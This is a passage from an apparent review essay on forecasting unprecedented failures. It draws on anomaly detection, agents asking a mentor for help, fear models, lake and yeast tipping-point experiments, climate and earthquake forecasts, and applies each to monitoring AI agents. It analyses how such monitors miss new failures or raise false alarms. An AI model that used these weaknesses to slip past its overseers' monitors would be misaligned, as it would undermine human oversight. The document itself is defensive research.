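A program can look for unfamiliar inputs by estimating how probable each input is and rejecting the improbable ones. For continuous measurements, it estimates a probability density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this method can fail even if the estimate is perfect, because the density depends on the units of measurement.

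If f converts a measurement x into a new scale, the density on the new scale is

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

The density falls where the conversion stretches the scale and rises where it compresses the scale. If the pause x between an agent's commands, in seconds, has density exp(−x), a pause of 0.01 seconds has a density of 0.99, about 20 times the 0.05 density of a three-second pause. If an engineer records the logarithm of the pause instead, the density becomes x exp(−x), and the three-second pause has a density of 0.149, about 15 times that of the 0.01-second pause. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but a detector that flags low density would rate the long pause as more suspicious on the scale of seconds and the short pause as more suspicious on the logarithmic scale.

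Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. For example, replacing each value with its percentile gives all values the same density, so nothing looks unusual. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the data follow a bell curve is therefore not enough to identify the anomalies.

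They also built an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and a few are white. The white pixels stand out to a person, but a perfect density model flags neither group and instead flags a certain dark grey. The two groups have equal density because the white pixels all have nearly the same colour, while the black ones are spread over a volume of colours a thousand times larger.

Researchers disagree about how far this argument explains real failures, such as image models that do not flag pictures from a different dataset. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) assume that familiar and anomalous images never overlap, and blame the failures on errors in the estimated density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two overlap. Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about any detector that reduces an input to one number. If different inputs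 can have the same score, some other source will produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends this result to several different sources that a single score cannot distinguish.

One remedy is to divide the density of familiar data by the density of a background source that represents possible anomalies. The ratio stays the same under a change of scale, because the change affects both densities equally. But someone has to choose the background, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as making an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. For an unseen failure, that distribution is unknown.

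An agent's commands are text, so they have probabilities rather than densities, and the coordinate argument does not apply directly, but the choice of categories causes a similar problem. Deleting a new file has never happened before if the log records each command in full, but is routine if the log records only the type of command.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation does not have to know whether it is dangerous if it can ask someone who does. Plaut and colleagues let their agent consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Their pessimistic result, that an agent must in general ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, holds even if similar situations call for similar caution. They call this assumption local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in situation x′, using it in situation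 x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

compared with the mentor's own choice in x, where L is a constant.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in about 90% of rounds and is wrong in about half of those. That makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing catastrophe. The agent's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

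The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension if the situations do not concentrate too heavily on a few difficult cases. If an adversary chooses every situation, Plaut and colleagues require the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter limit on complexity.

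The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answer. In other rounds, it picks a candidate at random, with probability set by the weights, and considers the action that candidate recommends. Before acting, it finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

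The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the agent acts only within a distance ε of a suitable example, a mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk. With a well-chosen ε, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrink towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The agent does not need to know L or see how close it came to disaster, but it will be only about as safe as its mentor.

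In this first model, the agent's score depends only on avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, adds ordinary rewards and lets actions permanently change which situations the agent can reach. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell, with no way back. It may end up in Hell if it explores and miss Heaven if it doesn't. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same situation and acts separately. Some earlier theories would instead count an agent in Hell as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there.

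The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks questions less and less often. If each step's reward is at most 1 and the bound on the total extra risk over T steps is r, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × r in total reward. That is about r per step, and r shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The guarantee is weak when a situation takes many numbers to describe. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps, for situations described by n numbers. Over a million steps, that is about 3% if n is 1 and 53% if n is 10. With ten numbers, the bound falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. An actual agent might ask much less often than this, and the paper suggests that starting with existing data could help.

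The most serious practical obstacle is the measure of distance. The paper compares its requirement to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which it calls a major open problem. The commands to delete a test database and a production database may differ by a single word. If the distance measure places them close together, local generalization fails, and the agent will treat the mentor's approval of one as approval of the other.

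### Learning danger by meeting it

A different approach is to train a model on danger. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that learn games by trial and error. Such an agent trains on its recent experience, so once it reliably avoids a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the training data, and the agent can drift back into the same mistake.

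"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" gives each agent a second neural network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that run as safe. The agent then receives a penalty for entering states that the fear model classifies as dangerous. Because the stored examples stay available for training, the agent doesn't have to repeat a catastrophe to retain what it learned from it.

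In a simple game, a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies by walking off the edge. Ordinary agents learned to play well but later began always walking uphill. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Atari games, where a lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with a fear model earned more reward than ordinary agents in all three games tested, but in one of them they died about as often.

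A game in which the agent balances a pole on a cart shows why lead time matters. Lipton and colleagues first trained the fear model to recognise the last few states before a failure. In the unsuccessful runs, it warned of danger in exactly the five moves before the catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. They then extended this danger period to 20 moves. In the more successful runs, the fear model often gave intermediate scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have helped the agent tell mild danger from certain disaster.

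This is good evidence that a model can learn to anticipate catastrophes it has already met, at least in simulation, but we can infer little from it about unseen failures. The pole can fall to either side, and the cart can run off either edge of the screen. Lipton and colleagues trained the fear model on whichever of these four catastrophes the agent reached, and did not withhold one to test whether the other three would prepare the model for it. Half of the training examples were dangerous states, so the model's scores would greatly overstate the probability of a rare catastrophe unless corrected for the base rate.

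Later work tries to reduce the need for direct experience. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) is inspired by how people learn fear from one another. Its agent uses a memory built from very few examples to avoid fatal states it has not entered, but someone still has to supply relevant examples.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Most unfamiliar situations are harmless, and a catastrophe can consist of familiar actions, such as giving an impostor the access that new colleagues get every week. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would therefore miss some catastrophes and raise many false alarms. Suppose that 5% of runs contain something unfamiliar, that one run in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, and that 80% of catastrophes involve something unfamiliar. The detector would miss a fifth of the catastrophes, and only one in 6,250 of the runs it flagged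 would end in catastrophe.

The learnability theorems also do not distinguish harmless novelty from the start of a disaster, because their definition of risk gives equal weight to accepting either one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest more precise measures for future work, since a program may handle some unfamiliar inputs well.

In the asking-for-help results, a familiar situation is nearly as safe for the agent as for the mentor, because the mentor chose the same action in a similar case. An unfamiliar situation may be safe or dangerous, so the agent asks for help. Familiarity in ordinary logs does not provide this assurance, because an agent can take a risky action many times and be lucky. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each time has about a 90% chance of going well a hundred times in a row, and by then it will look thoroughly familiar.

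A monitor could combine a fear model for known dangers with a detector for unfamiliar situations. It would still miss a new kind of failure that begins in a familiar way, unless the fear model happened to detect something in it that was also present in an earlier catastrophe.

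## Experiments and past records of collapse in nature

Experiments can partly test whether new collapses begin as earlier ones did. Ecologists have driven populations of yeast and water fleas, and even whole lakes, towards collapse while monitoring an undisturbed control. Records of past collapses are more plentiful, but researchers usually know how each record ends before they study it.

### Driving a system to collapse beside a control

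Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast on sucrose. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers transferred a small fraction of each population into fresh medium. A dilution factor of 750 means that they transferred one cell in 750, so a higher factor works like a higher death rate. Populations that started below a critical density died out, while those that started above it settled at a stable density.

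As the dilution factor rises, the stable density and the critical density approach each other until they merge at the fold described in the theory of critical slowing down. Dai and colleagues located the fold by growing yeast populations from many starting densities at eight dilution factors. The yeast could survive at a dilution factor of about 1,600, but not much above it.

The researchers then let at least 46 populations settle at each dilution factor and followed their fluctuations for five days. The standard deviation more than doubled as the dilution factor approached the tipping point, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) more than quadrupled. Both began to rise substantially at a factor of around 1,000. The time a deviation took to fade grew from less than two days to more than a week, with most of the increase above a factor of 1,200. Skewness,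 another proposed warning sign, showed no systematic change.

The first signs appeared a little over 60% of the way to the tipping point. This is a distance, not a lead time, because each population stayed at one dilution factor throughout. The number of days of warning would depend on how fast conditions got worse. The estimates also relied on dozens of identical populations, whereas a manager with a single population would have had five measurements in five days. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, a later yeast study, points out that measurements become noisier close to the tipping point, so an observer has to watch for longer when less time is left.

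Dai and colleagues also exposed some populations to salt for one day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones died out. The highest factor in this test was only 825, about halfway to the tipping point and below the level at which the fluctuations grew substantially. A one-day shock could therefore wipe out a population while the usual indicators still looked fairly normal. I expect any monitor that relies on slowing down to have the same weakness, since small fluctuations are a poor guide to how large a shock the system can survive.

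In an earlier experiment with water fleas, Drake and Griffen (2010) gave some populations less and less food and kept others on constant rations. By comparing the two groups, they found signs of slowing down as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the starving populations reached their tipping point. Dai and colleagues object that these populations probably declined smoothly to zero instead of collapsing abruptly, and that nobody had measured the tipping point directly. The result also depended heavily on the comparison between groups. In the single water-flea record that Boettiger and Hastings analysed, the variance trend alone was no better than chance.

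Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, moved the test to Peter Lake, where small plankton-eating fish were dominant and largemouth bass were few. They added 42 adult bass over two summers to the 39 already there. A neighbouring lake that bass already dominated served as the control. The added bass led to a surge in breeding, and by late summer 2009 there were about 1,300 young bass. The small fish declined, larger zooplankton became dominant, and the amount of algae fluctuated. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

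Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In the summer of 2009, chlorophyll variance in Peter Lake was far higher than in the control lake for long periods, and its lag-1 autocorrelation came close to 1. From early July, the estimated recovery rate was near zero for about four weeks. This happened about 400 days before the food web settled into its new state.

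The 400 days are a generous measure of lead time, because the count runs to the end of the transition. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the transition was already under way when they detected the warnings, and that they did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it. They also describe the conditions as ideal, since they pushed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a control lake under the same weather. The control lake gave no warnings, which is reassuring, but one lake is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

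### Acting on an alarm

Algal blooms suit prospective tests better, because experimenters can provoke them within one summer by adding nutrients. In *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (2015), Carpenter, Batt and colleagues reported signals more than 55 days before Peter Lake had a bloom of cyanobacteria, the often toxic microbes also known as blue-green algae. But autocorrelation also rose in nearby Tuesday Lake, which had no cyanobacterial bloom.

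*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* (2018) covers six nutrient additions, five of which led to blooms. The researchers tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and a statistical rule raised an alarm when these measures in an enriched lake differed enough from those in a reference lake. Warnings came between 1 and 57 days before a bloom, and the shortest might leave enough time to close a beach but hardly enough to prevent the bloom.

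In every case at least one indicator gave a warning before the algae peaked. Counting a warning from any one indicator is a lenient standard, because more indicators mean more chances of a false alarm. If four independent indicators each had a 5% chance of going off in a summer without a bloom, at least one would go off in about 19% of such summers. Only one of the six summers was free of a bloom, so the experiments provide almost no evidence of how often this would happen.

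*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers acted on early warnings of an algal bloom. They gradually added nutrients to one lake, left a second alone, and added nutrients to a third continuously. When the indicators in the first lake exceeded limits set beforehand, they stopped adding nutrients to it. Algal growth there quickly declined to conditions like those in the untouched lake, while a large bloom formed in the third. Michael Pace, who led the study, said in a University of Virginia news release that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

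This lake experiment is the best evidence from nature that such a warning can be useful. The researchers committed to the alarm threshold before they knew the outcome, and the alarm came early enough for them to change it. But they knew exactly what was destabilising the lake and could stop it, whereas someone warned of an unfamiliar danger may not know what to stop.

A successful intervention also removes the evidence that the alarm was correct, because a bloom that was prevented looks the same as a false alarm. The third lake partly solves this problem, although no two lakes are identical. In principle, developers of AI agents could run a better test by halting an agent on an alarm and letting an exact copy continue in a sandbox to see whether it fails.

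The lake experiments also supported the idea that measurements from many places at one time can replace a long record. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that variance and correlation between places rose before an induced bloom, with no discernible change in an unenriched reference lake.

### Histories chosen because they collapsed

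Most collapses in nature happen without an experimenter or a control. A researcher finds a fishery or lake that collapsed, then looks through its earlier records for warning signs. Boettiger and Hastings used simulated populations to show that this can lead to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which evidence that would be rare if a person were innocent is treated as near proof of guilt.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agency checks 100 lakes once a year for 40 years, and none of them is approaching a tipping point. Variance happens to rise strongly in 5% of the 4,000 checks, giving 200 alarms. Ten lakes collapse through bad luck, and six of these show the rise at their last check, because a run of bad years both increases the variance and ruins the lake. A researcher who studies only the ten collapsed lakes will report a warning before 60% of collapses, but a manager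 who responded to every alarm would have been right only 3% of the time, in six cases out of 200.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found no critical slowing down before stock market crashes, but it did find that variability rose strongly before every known crash. Variability also rose strongly seven times without a crash during less famous periods of rising prices. Looking only at crashes would therefore make rising variability seem a more reliable warning sign than it is. If there had been four crashes, for example, only 4 of the 11 strong increases would have preceded one.

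Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early warning signals although they have no abrupt transitions. Because these false positives are systematic, a longer record would only make them look more convincing.

Researchers who study real records also have to decide how large a change counts as an alarm. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found no established reference level for indicators of slowing down, so it flagged any value outside the range that had contained 95% of earlier values. If successive values were independent, 20 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Real values resemble their neighbours, which would change this figure, but the rule clearly creates many chances for a false alarm.

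Studies of well-monitored lakes have been discouraging. Gsell and colleagues (2016) examined five freshwater systems that had changed suddenly and whose mechanisms ecologists understood well. They found warning signs in most of them, sometimes long in advance, but the four indicators they used seldom agreed, so a manager would have had to know which one to rely on. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than those that used one.

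O'Brien and colleagues also found few folds, the kind of transition that the theory describes. If most abrupt changes in lakes are not folds, the indicators may work as the theory predicts and still score poorly and be of little use there. The experiments avoided this problem by creating the kind of failure that the theory describes.

Signals are even harder to interpret when a population's fate is still unknown. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signals in two threatened bird species. This could mean that the populations are not close to collapse, or that the analysis missed the signs. The paper notes that researchers assess signals after the event in simulations and laboratory studies, whereas managers have to judge species whose fates are unknown. It calls for criteria that specify how much change indicates imminent collapse.

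### Slowing down before epileptic seizures

A patient with epilepsy may have many seizures and long stretches without one, so researchers can count false alarms as well as correct warnings, which is harder with ecological records. They still disagree about whether the brain slows down before a seizure.

Maturana and colleagues (2020) analysed long recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 14 people with epilepsy. Signs of slowing down rose and fell over hours to days, and seizure risk depended on where the patient was in these cycles. Forecasts worked best when they combined slowing down with epileptiform discharges, the brief electrical spikes common in epilepsy. Wilkat and colleagues (2019) examined long recordings from 28 people. They compared variance and autocorrelation before 105 seizures with artificial data that imitated chance, and found no evidence that either gave warning.

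Both findings could be right. Slow cycles may mark days or hours when seizures are more likely, even if nothing distinctive happens just before each one. A patient could use such a forecast, for example by not swimming alone on a high-risk day, but it would be much less useful for triggering an emergency stop.

I think the positive result is weaker evidence for slowing down as a general warning than it first appears. Epileptiform discharges are specific to epilepsy, so a forecast that combines them with slowing down works partly because it uses knowledge of the disease. Doctors can also adjust a forecast using the patient's earlier seizures. For a kind of failure that nobody has seen, there are no known specific signs or earlier cases to use.

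### Putting a date on an Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would cool much of the northern hemisphere and reduce rainfall there. No instrument has recorded such a collapse, so forecasters have to rely on theory and indirect measurements.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in for the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Both variance and autocorrelation had risen. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold, fitted the corresponding equation and extended it into the future. They estimated that the collapse would occur around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

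Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of calculation with other temperature records and ways of representing the circulation, and got estimated dates ranging from 2050 to 8065. They also questioned the assumption that the past trend would continue in the same mathematical form, and showed that changes in the data can affect the indicators. Ships took few measurements in the 19th century, and the methods that fill the gaps can change the variance and autocorrelation, so a trend in either may partly reflect better coverage of the ocean.

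The range of 6,000 years means that the original forecast's 95% range was far too narrow, not that the circulation is stable. The forecast accounted for uncertainty within one model and one set of measurements, but not for uncertainty about which model and measurements to use. Forecasts of other unprecedented failures are likely to have the same problem, because there are no earlier cases to test that choice against.

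The speed of climate change makes the task harder still. In a model by Clarke and colleagues, a single record gives reliable warning only if the system responds about ten times faster than conditions change. They estimated the ratio between the response time and the time over which conditions change for real parts of the climate, assuming that conditions change over 50 years.

| Part of the climate system | Response time in years | Response time divided by 50 years |
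|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1,000–15,000 | 20–300 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 500–13,000 | 10–260 |
| Northern permafrost | 10–300 | 0.2–6 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 15–300 | 0.3–6 |
| Amazon rainforest | 50–200 | 1–4 |
| Convection in the southern polar gyre | 5–50 | 0.1–1 |

The ratio should be below about 0.1, and only the most favourable estimate for the polar gyre comes close. The estimates are crude and the limit comes from a very simple model, but the ratio for the Atlantic circulation is at least three times the limit. I would treat rising variance in the Atlantic circulation as a reason for concern, but I would not use it to predict a date for collapse.

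### Classifiers trained on simulated collapses

Real collapses are too few to train a neural network, but a computer can simulate as many as needed. Bury and colleagues (2021) generated a large library of random equations and moved many of them slowly towards a tipping point. They then trained a network to classify short stretches of data by which of three types of tipping point the system was approaching, if any.

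In tests on systems outside the library, including models of harvesting and epidemics as well as records of ancient climates, the network generally distinguished approaching transitions from neutral cases better than variance or autocorrelation did. Because very different systems behave alike near the same type of tipping point, the network could learn the pattern in simple equations and recognise it in a complicated system.

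This directly tests whether a warning can transfer, but the test covered only familiar types of tipping point in unfamiliar systems. For a danger monitor, this is like testing on a new agent that fails in a familiar way. A recent machine-learning model performed poorly in O'Brien and colleagues' study of lakes, where few of the changes were of the expected types.

Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, tested how far such learning carries over when the systems differ more. They simulated three systems on a grid in which each point influences its neighbours. The systems were a model of dryland vegetation (VDmin), a more abstract model (stochastic Ginzburg-Landau) and a standard model of a magnet (Ising). Each could change abruptly, change gradually or stay as it was. The researchers calculated 14 statistics from the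 simulations, trained networks on data from one or more of the systems, and tested them on all three.

They scored the networks with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of transitions caught. In this test, guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect score was 1. Networks scored close to 1 on systems they had trained on. On a new system, some did almost as well and others did no better than guessing.

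A network trained on the vegetation model recognised transitions in the Ginzburg-Landau model, but a network trained on the Ginzburg-Landau model did much worse on the vegetation model. Dylewsky and colleagues suggest that the two systems share warning signs, which are stronger in the Ginzburg-Landau model. A network trained on strong signs may have a threshold too high to detect weak ones.

If that explanation is right, staged failures may well have clearer precursors than real ones, because the people who stage them want something to detect. A danger monitor trained on staged failures could then miss a real failure with the same precursors in a weaker form. Training on subtle cases would help, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

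Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a network to recognise flickering, in which random disturbances push a system back and forth between two states before it settles in one. The training set contained 2,000 flickering and 2,000 steady series from simple equations. They tested the network on six other simulated systems, with 300 runs of each under both conditions. In the harmless runs, they temporarily increased the noise, so variance rose without the system approaching a tipping point. Variance alone had an AUROC of about 0.5 in most systems, while the network scored markedly higher in all six.

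The results on real data were more mixed. The network detected flickering in two temperature records from dormice about to hibernate and in a record of the drying of eastern Africa several thousand years ago. It detected none in two other dormouse records. The paper's discussion presents these two results as evidence that the network avoids false alarms, but a figure caption describes both records as containing flickering that the network failed to detect. All five records ended in a transition, so they cannot show how often the network would raise a false alarm in nature. The researchers also set the length of the network's windows as a percentage of the whole record, whose final length is unknown during live monitoring.

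A more basic limitation is that flickering can't warn of irreversible failures, because it consists of brief visits to the other state and the system must be able to return from them. A dormouse can cool down and warm up again several times before it hibernates, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't undo the deletion.

A 2026 method avoids neural networks and uses only the variance. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, starts from the fact that variance should rise ever more steeply near a tipping point. Near a fold, it grows roughly in proportion to

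1 / √(distance to the tipping point)

so it doubles each time the distance shrinks to a quarter. As each new measurement arrives, the method fits both a curve of this general form and a straight line. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row, and the point at which the curve becomes infinite is the forecast of the tipping point.

Masuda ran 100 simulations of each system and compared the alarms with Kendall's τ, the usual measure of a rising trend.

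| Simulated system | Tipping point ahead? | Average Kendall's τ | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two valleys | Yes | 0.78 | 100% |
| Overharvesting | Yes | 0.68 | 99% |
| Grazing | Yes | 0.79 | 96% |
| Steadily growing fluctuations | No | 0.87 | 0% |
| Overharvesting with a smaller capacity | No | 0.43 | 0% |

The system with steadily growing fluctuations had the highest τ of the five although it was not about to tip, so treating a high τ as a warning would have ranked it as the most dangerous. Masuda's method avoided this mistake, but the test favoured the method because the variance in that system grew linearly, which is exactly the alternative the method considers.

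A warning system could also raise no false alarms in 200 harmless runs and still have too high a false alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none, and nearly every alarm about a rare catastrophe would be false. Ruling out such a rate would take far more harmless runs, which are at least easy to simulate.

The forecasts of when the system would tip were much less reliable than the alarms. Masuda counted a forecast as close if its error was at most 10% of the distance between the starting conditions and the tipping point. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of forecasts met this standard. When an alarm came early, the predicted tipping point tended to be too early as well. The errors arose even though each variance was calculated from 100 measurements under fixed conditions, which few natural records could provide. Masuda did not apply the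 method to real data because there is little experimental evidence that variance grows without limit near real tipping points.

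## Earthquake and eruption forecasts tested against events

Ecologists tested most of their warning signs on collapses that they had caused or already knew about. Earthquake and eruption researchers have more often published forecasts and waited to see whether they were right, because earthquakes and eruptions keep happening regardless of what anyone predicts. Many precursors that looked convincing in hindsight did poorly when tested on events that had not yet happened, though eruptions have proved easier to anticipate than earthquakes.

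### The Parkfield experiment

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. The last two started at the same spot and broke the fault in the same direction, and a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before each.

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, proposed that each Parkfield earthquake broke the same patch of fault. In their model, plate movement loads the patch at a constant rate until the stress reaches a fixed limit, and each earthquake releases the same amount of stress. A disturbance can set off an earthquake early, but none can come late. The 1934 earthquake came about ten years too early for this pattern, so they left it out and fitted a straight line to the other five dates.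 The line put the next earthquake at the start of 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either side, so they expected it before 1993.

Researchers then installed more than 20 networks of instruments to record the expected earthquake and, if possible, to predict it days or hours ahead. They had some reason to hope for a warning, because in 1966 an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken about nine hours before that year's earthquake, and people had seen fresh cracks in the ground 12 days before it. Both could have come from slow slip on the fault. The new creepmeters could detect a few millimetres of such slip, and strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock stretching or shrinking by about one part in a billion.

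The forecast period ended without the expected earthquake. The closest thing to a short-term prediction came in October 1992, when officials estimated a 37% chance that the earthquake would occur within 72 hours of a magnitude 4.5 shock, but it did not occur in that time.

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, blamed the omission of the 1934 earthquake, which made the past look more regular than it was. With 1934 included, a rough calculation that treats all five intervals as independent draws from a bell curve gives the same central date, 1988, but a 95% range of about 22 years either side. An official review, NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), concluded that the forecast should have included the probability that its model was wrong. The forecast that the Atlantic circulation would collapse in 2057 left out the same kind of uncertainty. By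 1993 most estimates put the chance of a Parkfield earthquake at around 10% a year, which implies about a 30% chance of waiting at least another 11 years.

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It broke the expected section of the fault, but it started at the opposite end from the 1966 earthquake and ruptured in the opposite direction. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, do not count it as even a late success for the prediction, because an earthquake of this general description was reasonably likely by chance.

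The instruments recorded no clear precursor to the 2004 Parkfield earthquake. *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field* (2006) reports that strain changed slightly at a few sites in the last 24 hours, but the changes were not significant and did not match what a fault beginning to fail should produce. There was no magnitude 5 foreshock either. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the patch where the earthquake began was probably less than 30 metres across and that the slip there was smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake, so any precursor may have been too small to detect from a few kilometres away.

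The 2004 Parkfield earthquake was an unusually fair test of precursors, although one earthquake can't prove that others lack them. Researchers had named the place and chosen the instruments years ahead, and the signs they had collected from 1966 did not recur. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. The US Geological Survey is now preparing for the next Parkfield earthquake, and its priorities have changed. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) lists five groups of scientific questions, on topics such as how ruptures stop and why shaking varies, but does not include the search for precursors.

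### Missed earthquakes and time under alarm

Parkfield was a single forecast. Seismologists often use Molchan's diagram to score a method that raises many alarms. *Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan and Keilis-Borok, 2008) extends the diagram from time to space. The vertical axis shows n, the share of earthquakes that no alarm covered, and the horizontal axis shows τ, the share of time under alarm. Suppose that ten earthquakes strike a region in 1,000 days.

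| Strategy | Days under alarm | Earthquakes missed | n + τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Raise an alarm on one day in five, at random | 200 | about 8 | about 1 |
| Keep the alarm on permanently | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Use an informative precursor | 200 | 3 | 0.5 |

A permanent alarm misses no earthquakes, but it gives no information about when one will come. It lies on the same diagonal line as random guessing, where n + τ = 1. Molchan and Keilis-Borok measure efficiency as 1 − n − τ, which is the share of earthquakes caught minus the share that the same amount of alarm would catch by chance. The precursor in the table has an efficiency of 0.5.

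A permanent alarm can still be the right choice. If a missed earthquake causes a loss of α and a day of alarm causes a loss of β, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to raise the alarm whenever the expected number of earthquakes per day exceeds β/α. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a day of alarm, the alarm should be on whenever the daily chance of an earthquake exceeds one in 1,000, which could be every day in a very dangerous place.

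A forecaster can appear skilful just by knowing where earthquakes usually happen. Suppose 90% of earthquakes occur in a tenth of the map, and a forecaster keeps a permanent alarm there. The alarm catches 90% of the earthquakes and covers 10% of the area, for an apparent efficiency of 0.8 (the share caught minus the share covered). If each area is instead weighted by the number of earthquakes expected there, the alarm covers 90% of the total and the efficiency is zero. A monitor for AI agents could score well in the same way by flagging every run with write access to a production database. To show that it can detect when a run is going wrong, it would have to do better than a rule based only on permissions.

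Elaborate methods have done poorly in this comparison. In *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, Zechar and Jordan (2008) examined a ten-year experiment to predict Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. One model was based on changing patterns of seismicity, and another combined past earthquakes with fault data. Neither did significantly better than a smoothed map of past earthquake locations.

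An algorithm called M8, which looks for unusual patterns among smaller earthquakes, has a better record. Between 1985 and 2003, its alarms covered 9 of 11 earthquakes of about magnitude 8 and took up 33% of the weighted space and time. Random alarms of that size would catch nine or more about once in 800 attempts. For earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5, it caught 30 of 52 with 34% under alarm, an efficiency of only 0.24. Advance predictions began in the early 1990s, so the earlier results are retrospective. The alarms also last for years and cover regions many hundreds of kilometres across, so they might guide building inspections but are too imprecise for deciding when to evacuate.

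Another algorithm, Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), declares nine-month alarms when chains of small earthquakes pass enough thresholds. Zechar and Zhuang (2010) found that its predictions showed significant skill when they included two famous early successes, but fell just short without them. They believed that the developers had not specified those two predictions rigorously enough in advance.

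### Foreshocks

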